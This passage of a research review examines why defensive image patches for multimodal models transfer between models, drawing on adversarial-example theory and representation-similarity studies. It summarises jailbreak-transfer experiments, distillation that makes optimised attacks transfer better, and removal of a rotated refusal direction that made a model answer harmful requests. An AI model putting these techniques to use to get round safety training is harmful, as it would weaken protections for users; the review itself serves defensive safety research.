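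Random noise of the same size would typically shift B's score by only about 0.03. So a patch can work far better than noise on a target model but far worse than it does on its source model. DAVSP's gains against FigStep fit this pattern (40 points on its source model and 3 on DeepSeek-VL), although a shift in score doesn't convert directly into a resistance rate. A shift of 0.63 would stop most attacks if they leave B's score 0.5 short of a refusal, but almost none if they leave it 2 short.

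### A theorem about shared perturbations

Some sharing may be unavoidable whatever features the models use. Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, prove that two accurate classifiers must share some perturbations, under these assumptions:

- A generator g makes every image from a list z of d independent Gaussian random numbers.
- The generator is smooth, meaning that ‖g(z) − g(z′)‖ ≤ ω(‖z − z′‖) for some increasing function ω.
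- The two classifiers disagree on at most a share q of the images.
- No class of the first classifier contains more than a share ½ − q of the images.

Then the share of images for which some single change of length at most η alters both classifiers' labels is at least

1 − √(π/2) · exp(−ω⁻¹(η)²/2) − 2q.

If g stretches distances by a factor of at most L, then ω⁻¹(η) is η/L. For η = 2L and classifiers that disagree on 5% of images, the bound is 1 − 0.17 − 0.10, so at least 73% of images have a shared perturbation. With L = 1, d = 10,000 and images scaled to match the length of z, a typical image has length 100, so the perturbation is about 2% of the image's length.

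The theorem makes the existence of shared perturbations less surprising, but it doesn't explain why training a patch on one model would produce one. The theorem allows the perturbation to differ from image to image and to send the two classifiers to different wrong labels. The smoothness assumption is also doubtful. Fawzi and colleagues point out that the result covers every classifier, including human vision, so if people are robust to small changes, no smooth generator with a large d can describe natural images.

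Refusal fits the assumptions badly. With only two outcomes, refuse or comply, the last condition can't hold unless the models agree on every request (Fawzi and colleagues impose it only to simplify the statement). Without a defence, LLaVA-1.5-13B resisted 43.00% of FigStep's requests and Qwen2-VL resisted 73.60%, so they must have differed on at least 30.6% of them. The 2q term alone would therefore lower the bound by more than 60 percentage points.

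### Perturbations that fool only one model

In *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built perturbations that fool one classifier but rarely transfer to others. Nakkiran optimised them to make the source classifier predict a chosen wrong label while ten other classifiers still predicted the right one. They fooled the source classifier 98.6% of the time and a newly trained classifier 0.8% of the time. Ordinary perturbations of the same size fooled the two classifiers 99.6% and 52.1% of the time, respectively.

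Nakkiran then repeated the mislabelled-picture experiment. A classifier trained on ordinary perturbations reached 23.7% accuracy on normal photographs, but one trained on the non-transferring perturbations reached only 2.5%. The second classifier had learned the visible shapes with their wrong labels and learned nothing useful from the perturbations.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that they never claimed all perturbations work through useful features. They also add Nakkiran's perturbations to their plot of learnability against transfer, and the new point fits the existing trend. For classifiers, the exchange supports the shared-feature view, because perturbations without learnable content also fail to transfer.

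The result is less encouraging for safety patches. It shows that a classifier has enough weaknesses of its own to be fooled almost every time without exploiting any features it shares with other models. Patch training only lowers the loss on the source model and does not favour changes that other models would respond to.

This also makes the view hard to refute, because its supporters can always treat good transfer as evidence of shared features and poor transfer as evidence of model-specific bugs. The mislabelled-picture test helps because it measures the useful content of a perturbation separately from its transfer, but it exists only for classifiers.

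Nakkiran also objects that the formal definition of non-robust features is vacuous. For any robust feature, one can write down a fragile function that agrees with it on all the data, so every dataset has non-robust features by this definition. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their framework may not match the intuitive idea exactly, and they base their argument on the experiments.

### One patch for every image

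A safety patch has to work on every input, which makes it a universal perturbation, and universal perturbations seem to make less use of shared fragile features. In *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, Park, Wei and colleagues (2021) repeated the mislabelled-picture experiment on a ten-class subset of ImageNet. The new classifier's accuracy on normal photographs was 74.5% when each training image had its own perturbation but only 23.2% when the perturbations were universal, which is still above the 10% expected from guessing.

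They also varied how many images shared a perturbation. When two, four or eight images shared one, accuracy on normal photographs was between 57% and 61%. It fell to 34.3% with 16 images, 21.8% with 32 and 19.1% with 256, so most of the useful signal is gone by 32 images. DAVSP trains its patch on 940 requests, so if the same pattern holds for multimodal models, the patch would contain little of the signal that Ilyas and colleagues describe.

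Park and colleagues also tested how well both kinds of perturbation transferred to a second ResNet-18 with a different random initialization and to a VGG16, an older design. The universal perturbations transferred less well to both models, for every class. The researchers counted only images that had fooled the source model, so a weaker attack on the source doesn't explain the gap.

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found much better transfer for universal perturbations, with about half the labels changing on other networks. But their test counted any wrong label as a success, whereas Park and colleagues required a particular one. A safety patch also needs a particular outcome, since confusing a model doesn't make it safer. Park and colleagues' newer result is therefore the closer comparison, though it comes from small classifiers and faint perturbations, while a border patch is plainly visible.

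### Features that depend on the kind of training

Fragile features may also be useful only to models that learned in a similar way. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) extracted robust and non-robust features from classifiers trained on labels. They then trained new networks on each set in four ways: predicting labels, matching altered copies of the same picture (contrastive learning), filling in hidden parts of a picture, and removing noise from a picture.

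They scored each set by how well a simple classifier could use what the new network had learned, as a fraction of the result with ordinary pictures, and took the worst score across four kinds of training. On CIFAR-10, robust features scored 0.791 and non-robust ones 0.307. On Tiny-ImageNet, they scored 0.672 and 0.134. The non-robust features there still scored 0.645 when the network learned from labels, but far lower with the other three kinds of training.

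Attacks followed the same pattern, transferring well between three different architectures trained on labels but poorly between networks with the same architecture and different training tasks. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are closer to shortcuts for one kind of training than to real features of the world.

This narrows the view of Ilyas and colleagues but doesn't overturn it. Engstrom and colleagues had already acknowledged that some architectures might never learn certain fragile features, and the training task could also limit which ones a model learns. Many multimodal models use encoders from the CLIP family, which are trained on much the same task, so patches could still transfer among them. A patch trained on LLaVA-1.5 should do much worse on an early-fusion model, which has no such encoder. No published transfer test of image patches includes that comparison.

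### Fragile parts of robust features

In *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) doubt that fragile and robust features are separate. They argue that many fragile features respond to small parts of visible patterns, such as the texture of a dog's nose.

To test this, they trained classifiers on mislabelled images, so that only fragile features were useful, and tested them on images rebuilt to contain only robust features. If the two kinds of feature were unrelated, a classifier trained on labels assigned by a fixed rule should have done worse than guessing. Instead, it scored slightly above chance on versions of CIFAR-10 (11% to 14%, against 10% for guessing) and clearly above chance on a nine-class version of ImageNet (22% to 24%, against 11%).

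This may explain why transfer is partial. One classifier might rely on a dog's nose and another on its ear, while both respond to the whole dog. Springer and colleagues found that attacks aimed at a specific wrong label mostly failed to transfer from a standard classifier but transferred far better from one lightly trained to resist perturbations. *VEAttack* (2025) reports a similar pattern for vision-language models, where attacks made on more robust encoders transferred better. The features that models share most may therefore be the less fragile ones, which differs somewhat from what Ilyas and colleagues proposed.

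Park and colleagues' results do not fit this view neatly. Their universal perturbations contained recognisable pieces of the target class, such as the heads of dogs and cats, and kept some of their effect when shifted sideways. Yet they transferred worse than noise-like perturbations, so looking more meaningful to a person is evidently not enough to make a perturbation transfer better.

### Crowded representations

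A newer account, *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025), attributes the fragility to how networks store features. Networks represent more concepts than they have dimensions, so the directions for different concepts have to overlap, and a change along one also slightly changes others. An attack can add up many of these small changes. The same feature could be robust in a network that stored it in a direction that didn't overlap with others.

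Experiments on small artificial networks varied how strongly the inputs were correlated. With uncorrelated inputs, each network arranged its features differently, and 5% of attacks transferred. With inputs correlated in pairs, 33% did. When correlations tied all the inputs together, the networks arranged their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. When a network had enough dimensions to keep its classes apart, none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

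Stevinson and colleagues claim only that such crowding is sufficient for vulnerability, and the transfer figures come from the artificial networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) adds experiments on ResNet18 that suggest crowding is at least one cause. This account and the original one lead to much the same prediction about transfer, because in both the training data determine what models share. Similar arrangements of features are also central to the view that representations converge.

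### Evidence from vision-language encoders

In the largest test on encoders like those in multimodal models, *X-Transfer Attacks* (Huang, Erfani and colleagues, 2025) trained universal perturbations, limited to 12/255, and applied them to nine CLIP-type encoders not used in training. Perturbations from one source encoder removed an average of 48.4% of the nine encoders' classification performance. The average loss rose to 69.2% when the perturbations drew on 16 source encoders and to 75.6% with 64.

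The linear example can reproduce this rise with diminishing returns. Suppose each model follows a common pattern of signs on about 72% of features and departs from it at random on the rest, so that two models agree on 60% of signs. A patch built on one model then shifts a new model's score by 0.63. Building the patch on many models averages out their individual departures, but the shift can't exceed 1.4 because the new model also departs from the pattern.

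Perturbations made on encoders trained with satellite and aerial images looked like such images. This supports the idea that the shared weaknesses come from patterns in the training data.

The effect was smaller on complete multimodal models. The perturbation made using 64 encoders lowered the quality of LLaVA's captions by 25% to 30% and MiniGPT-4's by 26% to 29%, though it lowered BLIP-2's by 53% to 64%. On one question-answering test, MiniGPT-4's performance fell by only 4%. These results also count failures of any kind, which are easier to cause than a particular reply.

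Some evidence also suggests that models don't share these fragile features widely. *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) reports that ALIGN, an image-text model with a different architecture from CLIP, shows some robustness to perturbed images made using CLIP. Broadly similar training therefore doesn't guarantee that attacks transfer.

### From class labels to refusal

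A feature is useful only in relation to a label. CLIP learned from captions, which don't indicate what an assistant should refuse to do. Developers teach refusal later, when they train the language model. The argument of Ilyas and colleagues is therefore a reason to expect models to share fragile features for things that captions mention, such as weapons or warning signs, but not for refusal.

A patch could still work indirectly, by making the encoder register something like a warning sign that leads the language model to refuse. For this to transfer, the target's encoder must respond to the same pixels, its projector must preserve the change, and its language model must react in the same way. *Corrupted but Correct* (2026) suggests that the language model's reaction matters a great deal. In tests on 200 photographs, the language model amplified the false signal in images where attacks tended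 to work and suppressed it in images that resisted them. A measure of how easily an image can be attacked, from earlier research on classifiers, had no predictive power.

A patch can also change whether a model refuses a request without making the model any better at recognising harm. In a linear model, a fixed patch adds the same amount to every request's refusal score, which has the same effect as moving the refusal threshold. Suppose the model refuses when the score is above 0, a disguised harmful request scores −0.5, and a harmless one scores −2. A patch that adds 0.63 makes the model refuse only the harmful request, but a patch that adds 3.1 makes it refuse both.

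DAVSP trains its patch to raise the scores of harmful requests and keep the scores of harmless requests low. No fixed patch can do both in a linear model, so the patch's pixels must interact with the request inside the network. For the patch to transfer, a target model would need to share that interaction as well as the fragile features.

A version of the mislabelled-picture experiment could test whether fragile features for refusal exist. Researchers would perturb images that accompany harmless requests until one model refused, train a second model to refuse those inputs, and give the second model harmful requests with unmodified images. If it refused more of these requests than a model trained on the same refusals with unperturbed images, the perturbations would contain useful information about when to refuse. No one appears to have published this experiment.

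## The view that models converge on similar representations

A patch could also transfer between models that share no fragile patterns, as long as they organise their inputs in a similar way. Suppose LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2-VL each represent dangerous requests in one region of its internal space and harmless ones in another. Pixels that move a request towards the dangerous region in LLaVA might then do the same in Qwen2-VL.

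The best-known argument that models do organise their inputs alike comes from Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*. They propose that networks are converging on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they have different training data, different tasks and different kinds of input. (The name refers to Plato's cave, where prisoners see only the shadows of real objects. Images and captions are the shadows here.)

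### What converges

A representation, for Huh and colleagues, is a function f that turns an input into a list of numbers. They don't compare these lists directly, because the numbers in two networks have no common meaning and the lists may differ in length. They compare the similarities within each network. For two inputs x₁ and x₂, the kernel

K(x₁, x₂) = f(x₁) · f(x₂)

is large when the network treats them as alike. Two models converge, in this sense, when their kernels become more similar.

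To measure this, the researchers find the ten items that each model places closest to a given item and calculate the share that appears on both lists. The mutual nearest-neighbour score is the average of this share over all items and runs from 0 to 1. To compare a vision model with a language model, they use 1,024 captioned images from Wikipedia, giving the images to the vision model and the captions to the language model.

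Among 78 vision models, those that did well on a broad set of tasks resembled one another more than weaker models did. Better language models also aligned better with vision models, including those trained without text. But the alignment score reached only 0.16, compared with about 0.1 by chance. A score of 0.16 means that, on average, fewer than two of an input's ten nearest neighbours were the same in both models. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining gap from full alignment is noise or a real difference.

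"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes of this convergence. Fewer representations work for a model that has to do many tasks than for one that does a few. Larger models can express more functions, so they are more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Deep networks also tend towards simple solutions, which narrows the options further.

For an idealised world they give a mathematical argument too. Suppose that a model learns to tell pairs of observations that occur close together in time from pairs picked at random. Its ideal kernel is, up to a constant,

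K(a, b) = log [P(a, b) / (P(a) · P(b))]

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If knives and forks appear together in pictures four times as often as chance would predict, K is log 4, or about 1.4. If every picture also matches exactly one description, the descriptions of knives and forks occur together just as often, so a text model arrives at the same kernel.

Real pictures and descriptions don't match one to one. Huh and colleagues give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as a sentence that an image can't easily convey. Many harmful requests are also hard to convey in an image. For example, a photograph of a bottle of bleach doesn't show what the user plans to do with it.

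In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) prove a version of the hypothesis for joint-embedding predictive architectures, networks that learn by predicting the representation of one view of something from another view. The theorem requires that the same pairs of world states count as matching for images and for texts. On Balestriero and LeCun's analysis, next-token prediction resembles such a network with badly chosen views, so the theorem doesn't cover ordinary language models. A reply from November, *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous* (2026), disputes one of the proofs.

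### Comparing models with different coordinates

Much of the later debate uses another measure, centered kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith and colleagues (2019) brought to neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. One subtracts each model's average representation, computes the kernel for every pair of inputs, and compares the two resulting tables K and L entry by entry:

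CKA = Σ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² · Σ Lᵢⱼ²)

A score of 1 means that the tables are the same up to a constant factor. Suppose that three models represent four photographs with two numbers each:

| Photograph | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knife | (2, 1) | (−1, 2) | (1, 2) |
| Gun | (2, −1) | (1, 2) | (1, −2) |
| Kitten | (−2, 1) | (−1, −2) | (−1, 2) |
| Puppy | (−2, −1) | (1, −2) | (−1, −2) |

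The averages are already zero. In model A, the knife's kernel values with the knife, gun, kitten and puppy are 5, 3, −3 and −5. For example, the value for the gun is 2 × 2 + 1 × (−1) = 3. Each of the other three photographs has the same four values in a different order, so the squares add up to 4 × (25 + 9 + 9 + 25) = 272.

Model B is model A rotated by 90 degrees. None of its coordinates match model A's, but the knife's kernel values are still 5, 3, −3 and −5, so CKA is 272/272 = 1. CKA is 1 for any rotation Q, because rotation preserves the lengths of two vectors and the angle between them, so (Qa) · (Qb) = a · b.

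Model C halves A's first coordinate and doubles the second. The knife's values become 5, −3, 3 and −5, which puts the knife closer to the kitten than to the gun. CKA between A and C is 4 × (25 − 9 − 9 + 25)/272 = 128/272, or 0.47.

A CKA of 1 doesn't mean that the same internal change works in both models. Raising the first coordinate moves a photograph towards the weapons in A but towards the gun and the puppy in B. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) proves a related result about attacks on internal states. A safety patch avoids this problem in principle, because each model computes its own internal state from the patched pixels. If B's state were the rotated version of A's for every input, any patch that moved A's state towards the weapons would do the same to B's. But researchers compute CKA on ordinary inputs, so a CKA of 1 doesn't show that the rotation also holds for patched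 images.

### How much of the convergence holds up

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that wide networks get high CKA scores even when their representations are unrelated, if the number of test items is small compared with the width. Deep networks also score higher because researchers usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, and deeper networks have more pairs. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffle which caption belongs to which image, recompute the score many times, and count only similarity above the level that shuffling produces.

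With this correction, the correlation between a language model's ability and its CKA with vision models fell from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation for mutual nearest neighbours stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues conclude that models are converging on which items are neighbours, but not on the distances between them.

Even the agreement on neighbours may be fairly coarse. In a collection of only 1,024 items, there may be few other cars near a picture of a car, so two models can agree simply because there are few alternatives. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) enlarged the collection to 15 million items, and the agreement score for ten neighbours between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The score stayed stable when they instead set the neighbourhood at 1% of the collection. Vision and language models therefore seem to share broad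 categories but arrange the items within them differently.

Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer align better with vision models as they improve on reasoning tests. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026), Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues recovered the trend for newer models by using better captions. Across 21 language models, alignment correlated with general knowledge at 0.66 with detailed human-written captions and at 0.46 with Wikipedia's short, noisy ones. But they again used 1,024 items, so their result doesn't resolve the objection about fine detail.

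Most of this debate is about whether representations of images match representations of text. Transferring a safety patch is an easier case because the source and target models both receive the same patched image, and agreement is much higher between models with the same kind of input. Herbst and colleagues measured a peak score of 0.538 between two vision models, compared with 0.143 between a vision model and a language model. In tests by Koepke and colleagues, pairs with the same kind of input still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

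*Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) presents a more serious problem for this view. It reports a CKA of 0.864 between untrained language models and 0.612 between trained ones, so a shared architecture can produce high similarity before the models have learned anything. The flaw that Gröger and colleagues describe may inflate both figures, but the result is still a good reason not to treat a high CKA as evidence of shared concepts.

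In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) computed, for each word, the direction in a model's internal state that most raises the model's tendency to produce that word. They then compared how these directions are arranged in language models from different families. In late layers, the similarity (bias-corrected CKA) was 0.78. It fell to 0.57 when they replaced the learned middle layers with random ones but kept the learned output vectors for words.

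They then tested whether the similarity has any practical effect. They fitted a rotation from language models to the image features of Qwen3-VL-2B using 1,446 words, and used it to transfer directions for objects not among those words. Adding a rotated direction for "elephant" minus "dog" to a photograph of a dog could make the model report an elephant. These swaps worked in 87% of tests with rotated directions and 99% with Qwen's own.

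The effect was much weaker in image classifiers trained without text, where the rotated directions had 23% of the effect of the classifiers' own directions. Vision networks trained without labels or text had representations similar to those of other models but did not share these output directions. Models can evidently represent inputs similarly yet respond differently to a change in their internal state, and a safety patch needs both similar representations and similar responses to transfer.

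### Similarity and jailbreaks in 20 language models

The most direct evidence that similar representations help anything safety-related to transfer comes from attacks. Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) studied 20 open language models from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters, in *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, which later appeared as *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations*. None of their experiments used images.

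They disguised 313 harmful requests in 33 ways each, for 10,329 prompts. Each model answered every prompt ten times, and a judge model scored each answer from 0 (safe or irrelevant) to 1 (fully helpful with the harmful request). They call the average of the ten scores the jailbreak's strength and the highest score its success. A single answer would have been unreliable, since the ten scores included both a 0 and a 1 for nearly one prompt in five.

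To measure similarity, Angell and colleagues gave each model 10,000 harmless instructions and recorded its internal state at the last token, four fifths of the way through its layers. They found each instruction's 100 nearest neighbours in both models, then divided the number of neighbour pairs the models share by the number that appear in either. Huh and colleagues used a different score, so the values aren't comparable. Using harmless instructions keeps the measure separate from refusals, but Angell and colleagues chose the depth that best predicted transfer, which probably makes the relationship between similarity and transfer look somewhat stronger than it is.

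The study measured transfer by how well a jailbreak's strength on the source model predicts its success on the target model. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen jailbreak that works on the target was stronger on the source than a randomly chosen one that fails on the target. An AUROC of 0.5 means that source strength doesn't predict success at all, and 1 means that it predicts success perfectly. For each pair of models, the study averaged the AUROC over both directions of transfer.

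A jailbreak's strength against the source model predicted its success on the target better when the two models were more similar. No highly similar pair had weak transfer, but some dissimilar pairs also had strong transfer, so similarity may be sufficient but not necessary for jailbreaks to transfer. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. However, only six of the 20 models are that large, which gives 15 distinct pairs, and three of the six are 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama.

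All of this evidence is correlational, and other causes could produce the same correlations. Models from one family tend to share training data, which could give them similar representations and also make them vulnerable to the same prompts. Ability could also matter, because some of the jailbreaks encode the request in a simple cipher, which only works on models that can decode it. Two models of similar ability would then be vulnerable to similar prompts even if their representations differed.

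### Making two models more alike

Angell and colleagues therefore tried to change similarity directly. They used distillation, which trains one model, the student, to imitate the answers of another, the teacher. The student was the source of the attacks and the teacher was the target. They did this for three pairs from different families:

- Llama-3.1 8B as teacher and Qwen-2.5 7B as student;
- Qwen-2.5 7B as teacher and Llama-3.2 3B as student;
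- Gemma-2 27B as teacher and Qwen-2.5 14B as student.

Each student trained for one epoch on the teacher's answers to 52,000 harmless instructions, plus 5,120 of the student's own earlier refusals so that it would keep refusing harmful requests. It never saw the teacher's responses to harmful requests.

Similarity in the Gemma pair rose from 0.28 to 0.42, which means the two models went from sharing about 44 of every 100 neighbours to sharing about 59. The other two pairs gained 0.10 to 0.12. Most of the rise came early in training.

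Transfer improved in all three pairs by two measures, one weaker as evidence than the other. The weaker measure uses the fixed set of 10,329 prompts. Angell and colleagues selected the prompts that were strong on the student and averaged their success on the teacher. This average rose during distillation, but no prompt became more effective against the teacher, since neither the prompts nor the teacher changed. The average rose because a prompt's success on the student became a better predictor of its success on the teacher.

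The stronger measure uses new attacks. Angell and colleagues optimised attacks on each student in the same way before and after distillation, then tested them on the teacher. The attacks made on the distilled student transferred better in every student-teacher pair, at every threshold of attack strength on the student, even though the optimiser never used the teacher's weights.

Distillation is an intervention, so this is much better evidence than the correlation across 20 models. But the training changes more than similarity, because the student also picks up the teacher's wording and perhaps the way it tends to begin an answer. Transfer didn't follow the similarity curve closely during training, which Angell and colleagues attribute to measuring similarity at only one layer. A useful control would be to distil the same student from an unrelated third model and check that attacks on the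 original target don't improve.

### From similar representations to similar refusals

To explain why a safety patch transfers, the convergence view needs three things to be true:

1. The source and target models represent harmful requests in similar ways.
2. The patch changes both models' representations in similar ways.
3. That change makes both models refuse.

The evidence that models represent harm similarly is decent, but it covers only text. In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention*, Bosco and Srinivasan (2026) trained a simple classifier to detect harmful prompts from the internal state of Llama-3.1-8B. They rotated it into the space of Falcon-Mamba-7B, a language model with a very different architecture. The rotated classifier separated harmful from harmless prompts perfectly, even when the two sets had matched wording. When they fitted the rotation on mismatched prompts,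 the AUROC fell to 0.33, which is worse than guessing. On a difficult category left out of training, the rotated classifier scored 0.75 and Falcon-Mamba's own scored 0.78.

*Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that a refusal direction from LLaDA-8B, a model that doesn't write its answers strictly from left to right, had no effect on Llama-3-8B. This seems to be evidence against convergence, but the test applied the direction without rotating it first. The same test would fail between models A and B above, whose CKA is 1, so it doesn't show that LLaDA and Llama represent harm differently.

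Nobody appears to have run the equivalent test on requests that combine an image with text. A natural first test would be to rotate DAVSP's harmfulness vector from LLaVA-1.5-13B into Qwen2-VL and see whether it still detects harmful requests.

The weakest part of the argument is that no experiment has tested whether a patch changes two models' representations in similar ways. Similarity scores come from ordinary inputs, while a patched image is unlike anything in the training data. A patch could also act on the many dimensions that models don't share. Herbst and colleagues found that about 100 dimensions capture most of the agreement between vision and language models, though the language models have 1,536 to 5,120 dimensions. The number of shared dimensions could be much higher for two vision encoders.

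The jailbreak study offers little evidence about this view, because most of its 33 disguises are readable instructions or simple encodings. A role-play prompt works on many models because they can all interpret it. An image patch has no such readable meaning, and it reaches the language model through an encoder and a projector that may differ between models. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer Across Modalities* treats this difference as decisive for image attacks.

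A direct test of this explanation would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could fit a rotation between the internal states of two multimodal models on unpatched inputs, then record how the patch shifts the source model's state. They would rotate that shift and compare it with the shift the same patch causes in the target model. A patch of random pixels of the same size would serve as a control. If the rotated shift matched no better for the original patch than for the random one, convergence would be a poor explanation of transfer.

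Text models provide partial evidence for the final link, that a similar change leads to a similar refusal. Bosco and Srinivasan rotated a refusal direction from one model into another and removed it there, which made the second model answer harmful requests it would otherwise have refused. Removing a random direction had far less effect. Models still differ in how far they must move before they refuse, and a model with little safety training, as Zhou and colleagues describe Vicuna, may rarely refuse.

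The published patch results loosely fit the convergence view, since DAVSP's clearest gain was on LLaVA-1.5-7B, the target most closely related to the source model. But the two models also share a vision encoder, and three targets are too few to show a trend. Repeating the 20-model study with patches instead of jailbreaks would be far more informative.

### Shared concepts without shared fragile features

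Convergence and shared non-robust features are different explanations of transfer, though they are easy to confuse because both attribute it to something that models have in common. Two models can have the same kernel on ordinary photographs while relying on different features of the images. For example, two encoders could both place knives near guns and far from kittens, one by relying on outlines and the other on a faint texture that metal objects tend to have. Their CKA could be 1, yet a patch that imitates the texture would affect only one of them. Two encoders could also respond to the same texture but have different kernels, because one groups knives with weapons and the other with cutlery.

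Some evidence from image classifiers suggests that similar representations aren't enough for small pixel changes to transfer between models. Huh and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained without labels had representations closely compatible with those of networks trained on labels. But Li and colleagues found that attacks transfer poorly between networks trained on different tasks, even when the architecture is the same. The two findings come from different networks, so together they are only suggestive.

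Robustly trained versions of CLIP would allow a cleaner test. Robust training makes an encoder ignore faint changes to the pixels, and researchers could use CKA to pick a version that still represents ordinary photographs much as the original does. They would then train a faint additive patch on a multimodal model with the original encoder and apply it to one with the robust encoder. The patch should keep much of its effect if it works through shared concepts, and lose most of it if it works through fragile features.

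## The view that models share components and training data

Perturbations may transfer simply because the tested models are related. DAVSP's transferred patch had its clearest gain on LLaVA-1.5-7B, which has the same frozen vision encoder as the source model, LLaVA-1.5-13B. Both models process the patch with identical weights up to the projector, so it's not surprising that the patch affects both.

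Developers build most open multimodal models by attaching one of a handful of encoders to one of a handful of language models, then tuning the result on datasets that other developers have also used. Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024), in *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, point out that research on image attacks relies overwhelmingly on a few models, such as MiniGPT-4, InstructBLIP and LLaVA, which are often built on the same language models. Patch research uses much the same models, so a patch that works on three of them might do nothing for a model with different parts.

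If this view is right, transfer should be strongest between close relatives and should disappear between models that have nothing in common.

### What the tested models have in common

Five of the models in the patch tests have these parts:

| Model | Vision encoder | Connector | Language model | Training data for the combined model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | CLIP ViT-L/14 | two-layer network | Vicuna | 558,000 image-text pairs, then 665,000 examples, including LLaVA-Instruct and question-answering sets |
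| MiniGPT-4 | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | Q-Former and a linear layer | Vicuna | about 6 million image-text pairs |
| InstructBLIP | EVA-CLIP ViT-G/14 | Q-Former | Vicuna or FlanT5 | 129 million image-text pairs, then 1.2 million examples, including LLaVA-Instruct and question-answering sets |
| Qwen2-VL | vision transformer that began as a CLIP-type encoder | small network that merges neighbouring patches | Qwen2 | mostly unpublished |
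| DeepSeek-VL | SigLIP and SAM-B | two-layer network | DeepSeek LLM | public and in-house data |

EVA-CLIP and SigLIP learn to match pictures with captions, as CLIP does, while SAM-B comes from a model that outlines objects. A Q-Former is a network that condenses the encoder's output into a short list of vectors. (Schaeffer and colleagues list Llama 2 Chat as LLaVA-1.5's language model, but Liu and colleagues, who built LLaVA-1.5, list Vicuna.)

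The first three models are clearly related. All of them can use Vicuna as their language model, and MiniGPT-4 and InstructBLIP also have the same image encoder. LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP have different encoders but share much of the same training data. Both were trained on LLaVA-Instruct, a set of conversations that GPT-4 wrote about captioned photographs, and Liu and colleagues also trained LLaVA-1.5 on four other datasets that InstructBLIP had already used.

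The models may also have learned to refuse from the same examples. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, none of the open models they inventoried had any safety training on multimodal data, so refusals must come mostly from the language model. Vicuna learned largely from ChatGPT conversations that users shared online, some of which presumably contain refusals. Liu and colleagues added conversations from the same source to LLaVA-1.5's tuning data. It is much less clear whether Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL learned from similar refusals.

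Those two models are more distant relatives. They have their own language models, and their encoders resemble LLaVA's mainly in having learned from captions.

### Image jailbreaks on more than 40 models

Schaeffer and colleagues ran the largest test of whether shared components are enough for transfer. They studied jailbreaks rather than defences, but they optimised their images to make a chosen set of replies more likely, much as patch designers do.

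Most of their models belong to Prismatic, a suite whose models share training code but differ in their encoders, language models and training data. They added 18 models of their own by combining six language models with three choices of encoder. They used Claude 3 Opus to rate how harmful and useful each reply was. They had tried two other classifiers but often disagreed with their ratings. The Claude score has the advantage of not counting nonsense as a successful jailbreak.

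Each of 30 models served in turn as the source for optimising an image. The optimised image always jailbroke the source model, including on requests that weren't used to optimise it, so it was universal. It had little or no effect on any other model, even one that shared an encoder or a language model with the source. The result held whether or not the language model had safety training, and for different starting images and sets of harmful requests.

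Schaeffer and colleagues' 30 models include reproductions of both sizes of LLaVA-1.5, as well as DeepSeek-VL-7B, so their negative result covers close equivalents of two of the three pairs in DAVSP's transfer test.

Attacking several models at once didn't improve transfer. One image was optimised against each of three groups of eight models. Each image jailbroke all eight models in its group and none outside it. Optimising an image against eight models took no longer than optimising one against a single model.

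They suggest that images offer too much freedom. A 512 × 512 image has 786,432 colour values with 256 settings each, which gives about 10 to the power of 1.9 million possible images. A 20-token string has only around 10 to the power of 100 possibilities. The optimiser can perhaps exploit a separate weakness in each of the eight models without finding one that they share. This is their conjecture, and they did not test it by restricting the image.

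Schaeffer and colleagues also examined an earlier claim that image jailbreaks made on versions of MiniGPT-4 transfer to LLaVA and other models. The earlier work counted a reply as a success if it didn't open with a stock refusal, and it reported no success rates without the attack. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave LLaVA the prompt from the earlier work's showcase example without an image, the model produced almost the same harmful answer. Transfer can easily look real in a test without a baseline, and UniGuard's result on MiniGPT-4 has the same problem.

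### The exceptions are near-identical models

Schaeffer and colleagues then looked for conditions under which an image does transfer. They took models with the same encoder (CLIP), language model (Vicuna) and random starting weights in the connector, and changed one detail of the training at a time.

| Difference between target and source | Harm score on the target under attack | Harm score without the attack |
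|---|---|---|
| none (the source itself) | about 87.5% | about 15% |
| one or two extra tuning datasets | 40–60% | about 15% |
| three passes over the training data instead of one | about 40% | about 30% |
| two training stages instead of one | no transfer | – |

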